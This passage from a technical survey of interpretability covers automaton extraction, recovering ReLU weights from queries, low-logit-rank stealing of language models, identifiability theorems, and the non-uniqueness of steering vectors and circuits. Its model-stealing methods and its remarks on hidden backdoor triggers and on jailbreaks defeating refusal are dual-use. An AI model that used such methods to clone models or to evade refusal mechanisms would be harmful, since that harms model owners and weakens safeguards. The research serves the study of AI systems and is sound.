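On seven small benchmark languages, the method recovered the correct automaton from each network in under two seconds. In 36 of 54 experiments with randomly generated languages, it recovered exactly the language the network was trained on. An older method, which starts by splitting every dimension of the state space in two, did not finish within 1,000 seconds and often produced more than 60,000 states.

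The most useful comparison involves strings of letters and balanced parentheses. Weiss and colleagues trained two recurrent networks, a GRU and an LSTM, and ran L* for up to 400 seconds with each method of finding counterexamples. They measured how often the extracted automaton agreed with the network on its training strings, and how deeply parentheses could be nested before the automaton failed.

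| Network | Source of counterexamples | Agreement with network | Nesting depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRU | Comparing the two automata | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random strings | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | Comparing the two automata | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | Random strings | 94.19% | 3 |

L* learned one more level of nesting from each counterexample. Uniformly random strings rarely supply these counterexamples. With 28 characters to choose from, a random six-character string is "((()))" about once in 480 million tries. The table compares constructed inputs with these random strings, so it isn't evidence that constructed inputs beat natural ones. The training data were full of nested parentheses, and a search through them might have done much better than random strings.

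The method also found errors that ordinary testing had missed. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses had scored 100 percent on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, L* found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net" as an address. Random sampling found no counterexamples in 400 seconds beyond the one supplied at the start. But L* never produced a usable description of this network. The last automaton it proposed had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. L* does not tolerate noise, so it builds a huge automaton when a network only roughly follows a simple rule.

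Adriaensen and Maene applied the same method to small one-layer transformers, using the activation just before the output as the state vector. They extracted Moore machines, which are automata whose states can carry any label, not just "accept" or "reject". They trained three transformers on each of seven languages, using strings of length 32, and tested them on strings of length 100. They recovered the target machine in all three runs for five languages and in two of the three runs for a sixth.

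The method gave misleading results on the seventh language, the odd-number-of-1s example. The transformers trained on it did no better than chance on the last ten positions of the long strings, yet in two of the three runs the extraction returned the correct two-state machine within a quarter of a second. This is probably because the transformers were usually right on short strings, and the search for counterexamples stopped before it reached strings long enough to show the failure. Averaged over the three runs, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers on only about half of those last positions.

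Adriaensen and Maene also trained transformers only on strings that belong to the language. Some automata have a "garbage" state, which valid strings never reach because no continuation from it leads to acceptance. For the language of strings made only of 1s, the transformers got all of the last ten positions wrong on the long test strings. The extracted machine matched the transformers perfectly, and it was the target machine without the garbage state. No number of valid strings could have revealed the difference, because the two machines behave identically on them. The difference matters only if the network might be given invalid strings.

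### Reading weights from kinks

An outsider can also recover a network's weights by choosing its inputs. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, each neuron outputs zero on one side of a flat boundary and rises linearly on the other. The network's output is a weighted sum of these neurons' outputs, so its gradient changes only where an input crosses some neuron's boundary. The outsider can therefore move along a straight line through input space, look for kinks in the output, and compare the gradients on either side of each kink. The difference between them comes from the one neuron that switched on or off.

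For example, take

$$F(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + 2x_2 - 1) - \mathrm{relu}(3x_1 - x_2 - 2)$$

and move along the line $x_2 = 0$. The second neuron switches on at $x_1 = 2/3$ and the first at $x_1 = 1$.

| Stretch of the line | Gradient of $F$ |
| --- | --- |
| $x_1 < 2/3$ | $(0, 0)$ |
| $2/3 < x_1 < 1$ | $(-3, 1)$ |
| $x_1 > 1$ | $(-2, 3)$ |

The gradient jumps by $(-3, 1)$ at the first kink and by $(1, 2)$ at the second. Each jump equals one neuron's input weights multiplied by its output weight, which is $-1$ for the first neuron and $+1$ for the second. The outsider estimates each gradient with three queries, one at a point and one at a close neighbour in each of the two input directions. The kink's position determines the constant term. The first neuron's input must be zero at $(2/3, 0)$, so the linear function with slope $(-3, 1)$ has to be $-3x_1 + x_2 + 2$.

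A single kink does not determine the sign of a neuron's input weights and bias. The output bends downwards at $2/3$, so the neuron's output weight is negative. But $-\mathrm{relu}(3x_1 - x_2 - 2)$, which switches on as $x_1$ grows, and $-\mathrm{relu}(-3x_1 + x_2 + 2)$, which switches off, cause exactly the same jump in the gradient. In this example, the gradient to the left of both kinks distinguishes them. It is zero, whereas it would be $(3, -1)$ if the second neuron were on there and the first off. With $h$ neurons there are $2^h$ combinations of signs, and some earlier methods tried them all.

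Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, find the signs by solving linear equations. This works if the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent, which requires no more neurons than input dimensions. Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, avoid this restriction by using the identity $z = \mathrm{relu}(z) - \mathrm{relu}(-z)$. A wrong sign changes the output only by a linear function, so they can choose any signs and correct the total with one linear term at the end. The copy then matches the original's output on every input, though its weights may differ.

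Milli and colleagues also show that if a network with $h$ neurons returns its gradient as well as its output, about $h \log h$ queries are enough to recover it, whatever the number of inputs $d$. With outputs alone, the count is about $d$ times larger. A network with 1,000 inputs and 100 neurons has about 100,000 weights, so an outsider who receives one number per query needs at least on the order of 100,000 queries. With gradients, the minimum is on the order of 100.

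Both of these algorithms need the kinks to lie some distance apart. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021) drop that requirement in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*. They prove that a learner can copy any network with one hidden layer of $k$ ReLU neurons to within a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on Gaussian inputs, using a number of queries and computing time polynomial in $d$, $k$, $1/\varepsilon$ and bounds on the weights and biases. The copy is approximate because two neurons can be so alike that no fixed number of queries separates them. The algorithm finds a representative of each cluster of similar neurons and fits a combination of these by linear regression.

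When they published, nobody had a polynomial-time algorithm that could do this from random examples. Several lower bounds suggest that none exists, but they don't prove it. Some cover only algorithms that learn from correlations between the outputs and functions of the inputs, and others depend on unproved assumptions about how hard certain problems are on average. As with automata, the apparent advantage of choosing inputs is in computing time. Random examples may contain enough information, but extracting it seems to take too long.

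### Narrow bumps and hidden keys

Chen, Klivans and Meka also give a three-neuron network for which choosing inputs hardly helps:

$$F(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x - a) + \mathrm{relu}(x - a - \delta) - \mathrm{relu}(2x - 2a - \delta).$$

The function is zero everywhere except between $a$ and $a + \delta$, where it rises to $\delta/2$ and falls back to zero. Binary search cannot start because the gradient is zero at both ends of the range and almost certainly at the midpoint. As with the short intervals of the previous section, the learner has to try points until one lands on the bump, which takes on the order of $1/\delta$ queries. A backdoor with a rare trigger is hard to find for the same reason.

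A bump this small barely affects the average error, so a learner could ignore it. But scaling the network up by $\delta^{-3/2}$ makes the bump's effect on the error significant however narrow it is, and finding it still takes on the order of $1/\delta$ queries. The theorem allows for this because it permits more queries when weights are larger, and the scaled network has weights on the order of 30,000 when $\delta$ is 0.001. Unlike for halfspaces, then, the number of queries cannot in general be logarithmic in $1/\varepsilon$.

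For deeper networks, choosing inputs may not be enough to make learning possible in polynomial time. In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) prove a limit for ReLU networks of some fixed depth, assuming that at least one of two standard cryptographic problems is hard. No polynomial-time learner can copy every such network to within a small constant error on Gaussian inputs, even if it can query any point.

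Their proof hides a pseudorandom function in the network. Such a function has a secret key, and without the key nobody can feasibly distinguish its outputs from coin flips, even if they choose the inputs. A learner that could predict the network's output on new inputs would therefore break the cryptography. Cryptographic functions take bits and the network takes real numbers, so the network first rounds each number to a bit. If a number is too close to the threshold to round reliably, the network outputs zero.

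The proof doesn't establish how few layers are enough to make recovery hard, and Chen, Gollakota and colleagues leave open the cases between one hidden layer and the depth it uses. Daniely and Granot can recover most networks with two hidden layers, provided that the first is narrower than both the input and the second. The proof also doesn't imply that networks trained on ordinary data are this hard to copy, since it relies on networks designed to hide a key. It assumes that a researcher can only choose inputs and observe outputs. A researcher who can also overwrite activations can query each layer separately as a shallow network.

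### Language models with low logit rank

A table like L*'s observation table can be defined for a language model, with prompts as rows and continuations as columns. Each cell holds the logits for the next token after that prompt and continuation, shifted so that they average zero. The full table is enormous, but *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) reports that for many modern models it has approximately low rank, meaning that a weighted sum of a limited number of rows comes close to any other row. A researcher can therefore generate a model's response to one prompt by querying the model only on unrelated prompts. Unlike an automaton's table, which has few distinct rows, a low-rank table can have any number of distinct rows as long as few of them are linearly independent.

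*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) had already proved a learning theorem for low-rank tables of probabilities instead of logits. The theorem covers hidden Markov models, an early kind of language model. Modern models don't fit the low-rank assumption, because different prompts tend to have almost entirely different likely continuations.

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, December 2025) proves a version for logits. The learner can submit any text and receives the logits for the next token. If the table of logits is close enough to rank $d$, the learner can build a copy whose distribution over texts is close to the original's, using polynomially many queries and polynomial computing time. Ordinary samples of the model's text are not enough in general, because even a model of logit rank 2 can encode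 noisy parity, a problem widely believed to be intractable from samples.

The algorithm resembles L*. It keeps a table with reference prompts as rows and test continuations as columns. It draws new texts from the model, predicts their logits by mixing the reference rows, and compares the predictions with the real logits. When a prediction fails, the continuation that exposed the failure becomes a new column, just as L* adds an ending from a counterexample. Each failure reveals a direction that the earlier columns missed, so in a $d$-dimensional space predictions can fail only about $d$ times for each position in the text.

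The queries are mostly natural text. Each one joins the beginning of one sampled text to a stretch of another, with an arbitrary token at the join. The proof depends on this because it assumes low rank only on average over such splices. On less natural texts, the logits might not fit any low-rank table. Golowich and colleagues point out that Liu and Moitra's algorithm could query sequences that are exponentially rarer than natural ones. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* notes that, as with the narrow bump, some of a table's rank may come from very rare sequences that no algorithm can find.

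The theorem assumes a much better fit than anyone has measured. Golowich and colleagues tested a one-billion-parameter model, OLMo2-1b, on a table of 4,000 prompts by 4,000 continuations. As the rank $d$ rose from 5 to 500, the average error fell roughly as $d^{-0.1}$, a total drop of only about 37 percent. The theorem requires an error below $d^{-9.5}$, which for rank 100 is $10^{-19}$. Its bound on the number of queries also grows with the thirteenth power of the text's length, and for a text of 100 tokens that factor alone is $10^{26}$. In practice, a simplified version of the algorithm does better than these figures suggest. It produced a rank-4,000 copy of TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories. The copy writes readable but odd sentences, such as one in which a baby bear "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

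### What the copies leave unexplained

An outsider who copies a network gains only what an interpretability researcher usually starts with. Knowing that a neuron computes $\mathrm{relu}(3x_1 - x_2 - 2)$ doesn't explain what it represents unless one also knows what $x_1$ and $x_2$ represent. Beyond the first layer of a deep network, these inputs are activations that nobody has interpreted.

An extracted automaton is more informative, because it can be small enough to read. In the odd-number-of-1s example, its two states clearly stand for "even so far" and "odd so far". But, as with the tic-tac-toe lookup table, the right behaviour doesn't reveal the mechanism. L* would return the same two-state machine for a network that flips a stored bit at every 1 and for one that counts all the 1s and checks at the end whether the total is odd. A transformer doesn't carry a state from one symbol to the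 next as an automaton does, since it can draw on the whole string at once.

The regions of activation space connect the automaton to the network's internals, which Adriaensen and Maene count as a key strength of the method. The regions show that the automaton's state can be decoded from the activations. But neither Adriaensen and Maene nor Weiss and colleagues moved an activation from one region to another to test whether the network then behaved as the automaton predicts. The low-logit-rank copy has even less connection to the network's internals. It consists of stored logits for reference prompts and a procedure for mixing them, and neither needs to correspond to any vector that the original model computes.

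## Proofs about what observation cannot settle

Some questions about a trained network cannot be settled by any number of natural inputs. They differ from questions that depend on a rare counterexample, since a researcher can in principle find even a one-in-a-million case by collecting enough inputs. In the previous section, for example, valid strings could not show whether a transformer had learned an automaton's garbage state, because valid strings never lead there. Such questions concern *identifiability*, which is whether unlimited evidence of the available kind leaves only one answer, up to stated equivalences (such as the order in which the features are listed).

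### Two properties that always agree

Suppose a text can have two properties. Let $a = 1$ if it is a customer complaint and $b = 1$ if its tone is angry, and let each be 0 otherwise. In the natural data, every complaint is angry and nothing else is, so $a$ and $b$ always agree. At some layer the activation is

$$h = a\,u + b\,v,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular vectors of length one. The network's output is $v \cdot h$, which equals $b$. It reads the anger and ignores whether the text is a complaint.

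Natural inputs produce only two activations, $0$ and $u + v$. A probe along either $u$ or $v$ decodes both complaints and anger perfectly, even though the output does not depend on $u$. The mean differences for complaints and anger are both $u + v$. A sparse autoencoder needs only the feature $u + v$ to reconstruct every activation.

Now take a second network with the same activations but with output $u \cdot h$, which reads only whether the text is a complaint.

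| $a$ (complaint) | $b$ (angry) | Occurs naturally? | Activation | First network's output | Second network's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | Yes | $0$ | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | $u + v$ | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | No | $u$ | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | No | $v$ | 1 | 0 |

The two networks match on every natural input, in their activations as well as their outputs. Only a state with $a$ and $b$ unequal separates them. (In a network this small, one could also read the answer off the weights, but the later layers of a real network don't reduce to a single dot product.)

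A researcher can reach such a state by overwriting the activation or by writing a calm complaint. Overwriting shows that the later layers of the first network respond to movement along $v$ but not along $u$. It doesn't show which direction stands for anger, since natural inputs revealed only their sum. The calm complaint produces the activation $u$ and so does show this, but only if the network applies the same formula to a kind of text that was absent from training. Nothing in training required that, because the formula fits the two natural rows of the table and the network could do anything in the other two.

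In causal inference, this problem is called a lack of overlap. If a hospital gives a drug to every patient it puts on bed rest and to nobody else, you can't use its records to separate the effect of the drug from the effect of the rest, however many patients it treats. If a few patients received one without the other, the question would again be how many queries one needs.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the same obstacle for an autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts differing in several concepts. The autoencoder provably recovers the concepts that vary separately, but if sentiment and topic always change together, it will recover something that corresponds to neither.

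### Pearl's ladder

Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues apply them to a language model that refuses some requests. Let $h$ be the activation at some layer, and let $y$ be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies.

| Rung | Question | A positive result supports | It leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Association | Does $h$ predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
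| Intervention | Does replacing $h$ change how often the model refuses? | Changing $h$ here changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is *the* refusal mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt that jailbroke the model, what change to $h$ would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused refusal on this run | Whether the same change works on other prompts |

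On the first rung, the researcher compares $p(y \mid h)$ with $p(y)$. On the second, the researcher compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with $p(y)$, where the intervention $do(h := \tilde h)$ sets $h$ to $\tilde h$. Evidence from one rung doesn't in general support claims on the next. In Li and colleagues' two-part activation, for example, a probe could decode the property perfectly, yet erasing it changed nothing.

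Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about a particular activation, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with that activation changed, whereas nobody can observe how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it. Counterfactuals about concepts remain hard. To find out whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, a researcher must know which change to the activation amounts to that recognition and nothing else.

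### Factors that no amount of data can separate

*Causal representation learning* is the study of when one can recover the hidden factors behind a dataset. In the standard setup, factors $z = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ produce an observation $x = g(z)$. For example, $x$ might be a photograph of several balls, and $z$ their positions. The learner sees many values of $x$ but knows neither $z$ nor $g$.

Without further assumptions, the learner cannot recover the underlying factors from observation alone. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) credits this result to Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and Locatello and colleagues (2019), and notes that it holds even when the factors are statistically independent, which might seem the easy case.

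A rotation shows why. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, then so do

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Suppose someone claims that the true factors are $z_1'$ and $z_2'$. A function that undoes the rotation and then applies $g$ produces exactly the same data from these factors, so no sample can count against the claim. The same argument works for continuous factors with other distributions. We can transform each factor to a normal distribution, rotate, and then reverse the transformation. The new factors have the same distribution as the old ones, but each new factor depends on both old ones.

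The stretching step relies on $g$ being allowed to be nonlinear. If $g$ has to be linear and the factors aren't normally distributed, the argument fails, and classical methods can recover independent factors. Sparse autoencoders rely on similar assumptions, since they treat activations as sums of a few fixed directions. But as Joshi and colleagues point out, training one finds a sparse set of directions that reconstruct the activations well, but doesn't show that no other set would do so.

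Factors that influence one another add a further ambiguity. Suppose that landscape photographs depend on a site's altitude $A$ in kilometres and its temperature $T$ in degrees Celsius, where

$$T = 15 - 6.5A + U$$

and $U$ is how warm the site is for its altitude. One can describe every photograph by $A$ and $T$, with altitude influencing temperature. One can describe it equally well by $A$ and $U$, with no influence between them. von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, use this kind of substitution, in which the independent noise terms replace the causal variables, to show that a single set of observations offers no hope of recovering the causal variables in general.

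### What experiments on the causes of the data add

Now suppose someone heats or cools every site to exactly 20 °C. In the first description, this changes temperature and stops it from depending on altitude. In the second, it makes $U$ equal to $5 + 6.5A$, so $U$ now depends on altitude when it didn't before. If the learner can assume that the experiment acted on one factor and removed all other influences on it, the second description is wrong.

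Warming every site by 5 °C would not have distinguished the two descriptions, because it adds 5 to $T$ in one and 5 to $U$ in the other. This is why von Kügelgen and colleagues need *perfect* interventions, which remove every influence on a factor.

In Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues' *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022), the function $g$ is a polynomial that never maps two settings of the factors to the same observation. The first of the proof's two steps shows that ordinary data determine the factors $z$ up to an affine map, meaning that the learner's factors satisfy $\hat z = Az + c$ for some invertible matrix $A$. For example, suppose there is one factor, the observation $x$ contains terms up to $z^2$, and the learner's function has the same degree. If $\hat z$ contained a $z^2$ term, then $\hat z^2$ would contain $z^4$, which $x$ does not contain, so $\hat z$ has to be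 linear in $z$.

The learner then receives a second dataset in which some factor $z_i$ has a fixed value. Without being told which factor or what value, it has to make one of its learned factors, $\hat z_k$, constant on this dataset. By the first step, $\hat z_k$ is a weighted sum of the true factors plus a constant. The true factors other than $z_i$ still vary freely, so their weights must be zero. This leaves $\hat z_k = e z_i + c_k$, which is the true factor up to scale and shift.

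If $g$ can be any smooth invertible function, one intervention per factor is no longer enough for this method. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use two per factor and compare how common each observation is in the two resulting datasets. Everything except the altered factor behaves the same way in both and cancels, so the ratio depends only on that factor. If the factor is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and has mean 0 in one dataset and 1 in the other, the logarithm of the ratio is $z_i - \tfrac12$. The learner can therefore calculate the factor from the data without observing it directly. In general, the learner doesn't know the distributions, so it recovers the factor only up to a possibly non-linear change of scale.

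| Theorem | Function $g$ | Data required | Recovers the factors up to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Injective polynomial | Ordinary data, plus one dataset per factor with that factor fixed | Order, scale and shift |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two factors | Any smooth invertible function | Ordinary data, plus one perfect intervention per factor | Order and invertible rescaling of each factor |
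| von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number of factors | Any smooth invertible function | Two perfect interventions per factor, in known pairs | Order and invertible rescaling of each factor |
| Varıcı and colleagues | Any smooth invertible function | Ordinary data, plus two perfect interventions per factor, pairs unknown | Order and invertible rescaling of each factor |

For ten factors, the third row requires 20 datasets. The last three theorems also recover which factors influence which. They assume that each intervention changes the distribution of the factor it targets nearly everywhere. Von Kügelgen and colleagues add technical conditions that rule out coincidences, such as two influences cancelling exactly. They also prove that interventions alone cannot narrow the answer beyond what is listed in the last column of their rows.

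Ahuja and colleagues' theorem about interventions also covers a subset of ordinary data in which one factor happens to have a fixed value, such as all the photographs with the same background colour. Their learner could therefore use such a subset without anyone intervening, provided that someone knows how to select it. They also prove that ordinary data alone are enough if every combination of the factors' possible values can occur. So their polynomial setting requires variety in the combinations, and an experiment is only one way to get it.

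The complaint example has no such variety. Ahuja and colleagues require the factors to fill some region of the space of possible values, but two properties that always agree lie on a line (or at two points, if they are yes/no properties). Adding a dataset in which $a$ is fixed and $b$ varies only adds a second line, so their theorem still doesn't apply.

### What carries over to trained networks

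All of these theorems concern interventions on the causes of the data. The equivalent for a language model is to change what the text is about or how it is written, which requires a synthesised input or a carefully selected natural one. Overwriting an activation is a different kind of intervention, because the theorems assume that every dataset comes from the same function $g$, and an overwritten activation may not be $g(z)$ for any setting of the factors.

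One can still apply the theorems to a network by letting $x$ be the activation instead of the text, since the activation is also a function of the factors that shaped the text. The theorems then suggest collecting texts in which the properties of interest vary separately, including sets in which one property stays fixed. For the complaint example, this means collecting calm complaints and angry texts that aren't complaints.

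The other assumptions are harder to meet. The activation has to preserve every factor, so it needs at least as many dimensions as there are factors, whereas researchers who train sparse autoencoders usually look for many more features than dimensions. Ahuja and colleagues' polynomial version needs much more room than that, because the data must have a dimension for every possible term. With 1,000 factors and terms up to degree two, this comes to 501,501 dimensions, and a language model's activations typically have a few thousand. (They relax this when most of the polynomial's coefficients are zero.)

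Even if all the assumptions held, the theorems would establish only what the activation encodes. A researcher could use them to match $u$ to complaints and $v$ to anger correctly, but they would not show that the output is unaffected by $u$. To learn that, the researcher has to intervene inside the network or compare outputs on texts where the two properties differ.

Recovering the right factors also doesn't guarantee that a model built from them will predict what happens when someone acts on the system. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate this with a simplified model of cholesterol. Two kinds, LDL and HDL, vary independently with mean 0 and equal variance, and the average heart disease score is $2\,\mathrm{LDL} - \mathrm{HDL}$. A researcher who records only total cholesterol finds that the score rises by 0.5 for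 each extra unit. The researcher's model therefore predicts a rise of 0.5 whenever someone raises total cholesterol by one unit, but the score actually rises by 2 if the added unit is LDL and falls by 1 if it is HDL.

The researcher could reply that neither action was a proper intervention on total cholesterol. But Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this defence works for every model that fits the passive data. If an action counts as an intervention only when it has the effect the model predicts, no experiment can contradict the model. They conclude that a researcher has to specify which actions count as which interventions before a causal model makes testable predictions.

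This also applies to the identifiability theorems. A theorem may guarantee the right factors from datasets in which someone changed one factor at a time, but the resulting model can still mispredict the effects of a later action that changes two together, as many real actions do. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore argue that we need assumptions about all the actions we might take, not only those that produced the data.

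Steering raises the same problem. Adding the mean difference for complaints, $u + v$, to the first network's activation raises its output by one, and a researcher might conclude that the network responds to complaints. But this addition also changes $b$, just as raising total cholesterol also changes LDL, HDL or both.

### Steering vectors and circuits that pass the same tests

Intervening on activations also leaves ambiguities. In the first network, adding $v$, $u + v$ or $v + 5u$ has the same effect on the output, because the output doesn't depend on $u$. A researcher who judges vectors by their effects can't tell which of them is the direction for anger.

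Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) extend this argument to language models in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Adding a steering vector $v$ with a small strength $\alpha$ changes the output logits by approximately $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ gives how strongly each logit responds to each entry of the activation. If $J v_0 = 0$ for some nonzero $v_0$, then adding any multiple of $v_0$ to $v$ leaves this approximate change the same, so infinitely many steering vectors produce it.

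However, $J$ differs from prompt to prompt. Under Venkatesh and Kurapath's definition, two vectors are equivalent only if they give the same outputs on every prompt, so $v_0$ would have to satisfy $J v_0 = 0$ for every prompt. Their proof doesn't show that such a direction exists, and it is limited to the linear approximation.

Their experiments used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 3 billion. They steered each towards five traits, such as formality and politeness, and then added a random perpendicular unit vector to the steering vector. On average this shifted the trait scores by 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. They count shifts below 0.2 as negligible. A random direction among thousands of dimensions will rarely line up with anything that affects a trait, which weakens this evidence. In their most striking case, two sentiment vectors for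 Llama, obtained by different methods, pointed in partly opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54) and had similar effects. That could also happen if neither vector affected sentiment much.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) goes further, using a geometric model of steering in which different combinations of underlying concepts can produce the same difference vector. In some of these combinations, interference from other concepts outweighs the effect on the target, so the difference vector doesn't even determine whether steering will help or hurt.

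The same non-uniqueness affects *circuits*, the parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for some behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check the possible explanations by brute force. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried two common strategies for finding explanations.

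In the first, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else deleted, and found 85. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 536 valid interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

In the second, they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". For each version, they assigned the intermediate steps to groups of neurons, copied those groups' activations from one run into another, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these swaps that produced the predicted output. They found 159 different assignments with a perfect score, including at least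 one for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2 percent did under the second.

These networks were trained on very simple tasks, which probably inflates the counts. XOR has only four distinct inputs, so many different gates agree on all of them, and a network with spare neurons may contain several subnetworks that are each enough to produce the behaviour. In that case, the only mistake is to call one of them *the* circuit. Méloux and colleagues found that training networks on more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers, which were still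 only three neurons wide, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Exhaustive counts are infeasible for language models, so it is unclear how much of this carries over to them.

One response is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make identical predictions. Similarly, an explanation may be good enough for its purpose if it lets us predict and control a network's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously but also consider stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They doubt that preferring simpler circuits would be enough, because it didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

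### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

To test whether a network implements an algorithm, a researcher first has to translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a circuit that receives four bits and computes $D_1$, which is 1 if the first two bits match. The circuit also computes $D_2$ directly from all four bits and outputs it. $D_2$ is 1 if the bits match in both pairs or in neither. The circuit never checks the second pair separately, but that pair matches exactly when $D_1 = D_2$, so relabelling the circuit's variables can give an algorithm that checks each pair separately and then compares the results. Whether the circuit implements this algorithm depends on whether such relabelling is allowed.

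In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, if any invertible translation is allowed, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that performs the task. The test then cannot show which algorithm a network uses. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output. The translation can then work like an enormous lookup table that matches each activation to the input that produced it and, after each swap, supplies an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires.

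Sutter and colleagues then showed that one can learn such translations in practice. In their main language task, a model reads a sentence about two people, say Juana and Kristi, in which Kristi gives something away, and has to name Juana as the recipient. The algorithm they tested has one intermediate variable that records the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear translation, the algorithm aligned perfectly with Pythia language models whose weights were still random. It also aligned, though less closely, with fully trained Pythia models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. In a smaller network trained to compare pairs of vectors, the relevant variables had seemed easy to find in the early layers and hard to find in the third when the translation was linear, but this difference disappeared with the non-linear translation.

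The usual reply is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations of the activation space. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear translations rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only at the end. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* notes that a rotation was also enough to find the expected algorithm in a network trained on the comparison task. In August 2025 it reported that no pretrained large language model was known to encode a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do.

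But restricting the search to linear translations makes the conclusion depend on the linear representation hypothesis, which researchers want to test. If a network encodes a variable non-linearly, a linear search will miss it, and a search flexible enough to find it may also find variables that aren't there. This is the dilemma in Sutter and colleagues' title. They find the linear results intuitively more convincing but say they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear translations also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so they too may have learned part of the task themselves.

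A better safeguard may be to test the translation on new cases, though the choice of cases matters. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear translation on sentences with one set of names, it worked on new sentences with those names but had low accuracy on sentences with different names. Their theorem proves only that a translation exists, not that one learned from limited data will work on new cases.

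Neither restriction makes the explanation unique. Méloux and colleagues' second strategy assigned the algorithm's steps directly to groups of neurons, without rotating the activation space, and 159 assignments still passed every swap.

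## Evidence from natural data: probes, dictionaries and retrieved examples

When natural data can settle a question, passive methods have advantages over interventions. A forward pass produces an activation at every token, and researchers can reuse the recordings for any number of questions, whereas an intervention is usually useful only for the question that prompted it. Researchers can also use the recordings to estimate how often a feature is active. If it is active on 2 percent of the tokens in a representative sample, it is active on about 2 percent of the tokens the model ordinarily processes. Passive methods also avoid putting the model in off-distribution states.

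Passive methods can also turn up things that researchers would be unlikely to test for. Early versions of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or some other language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a tool that translates activations into text on five such transcripts. The translations mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model switched to it, and almost never mentioned any other foreign language. In the Russian case, they mentioned Russian before the one plausible cue in the prompt, the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced that word with "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left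 in the original language, and then found such examples.

### How much text a rare property needs

If a property occurs at a fraction $p$ of tokens, seeing it $k$ times takes about $k/p$ tokens. Twenty examples of a one-in-a-million token therefore need about 20 million tokens. That is only an average. There is a 47 percent chance that 20 million tokens contain fewer than 20 examples, and to be 95 percent sure of 20 one needs about 28 million. The chance of missing the property completely in $n$ independent samples is

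$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn},$$

which for a one-in-a-million token is 37 percent after a million tokens and 5 percent after three million.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, stored 26 million activations from one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B, each with the text around it. They say the SAEs in their comparison were trained on around a billion activations.

| Frequency of the property | Expected examples in 26 million tokens | Chance of no example in 26 million | Expected examples in 1 billion tokens |
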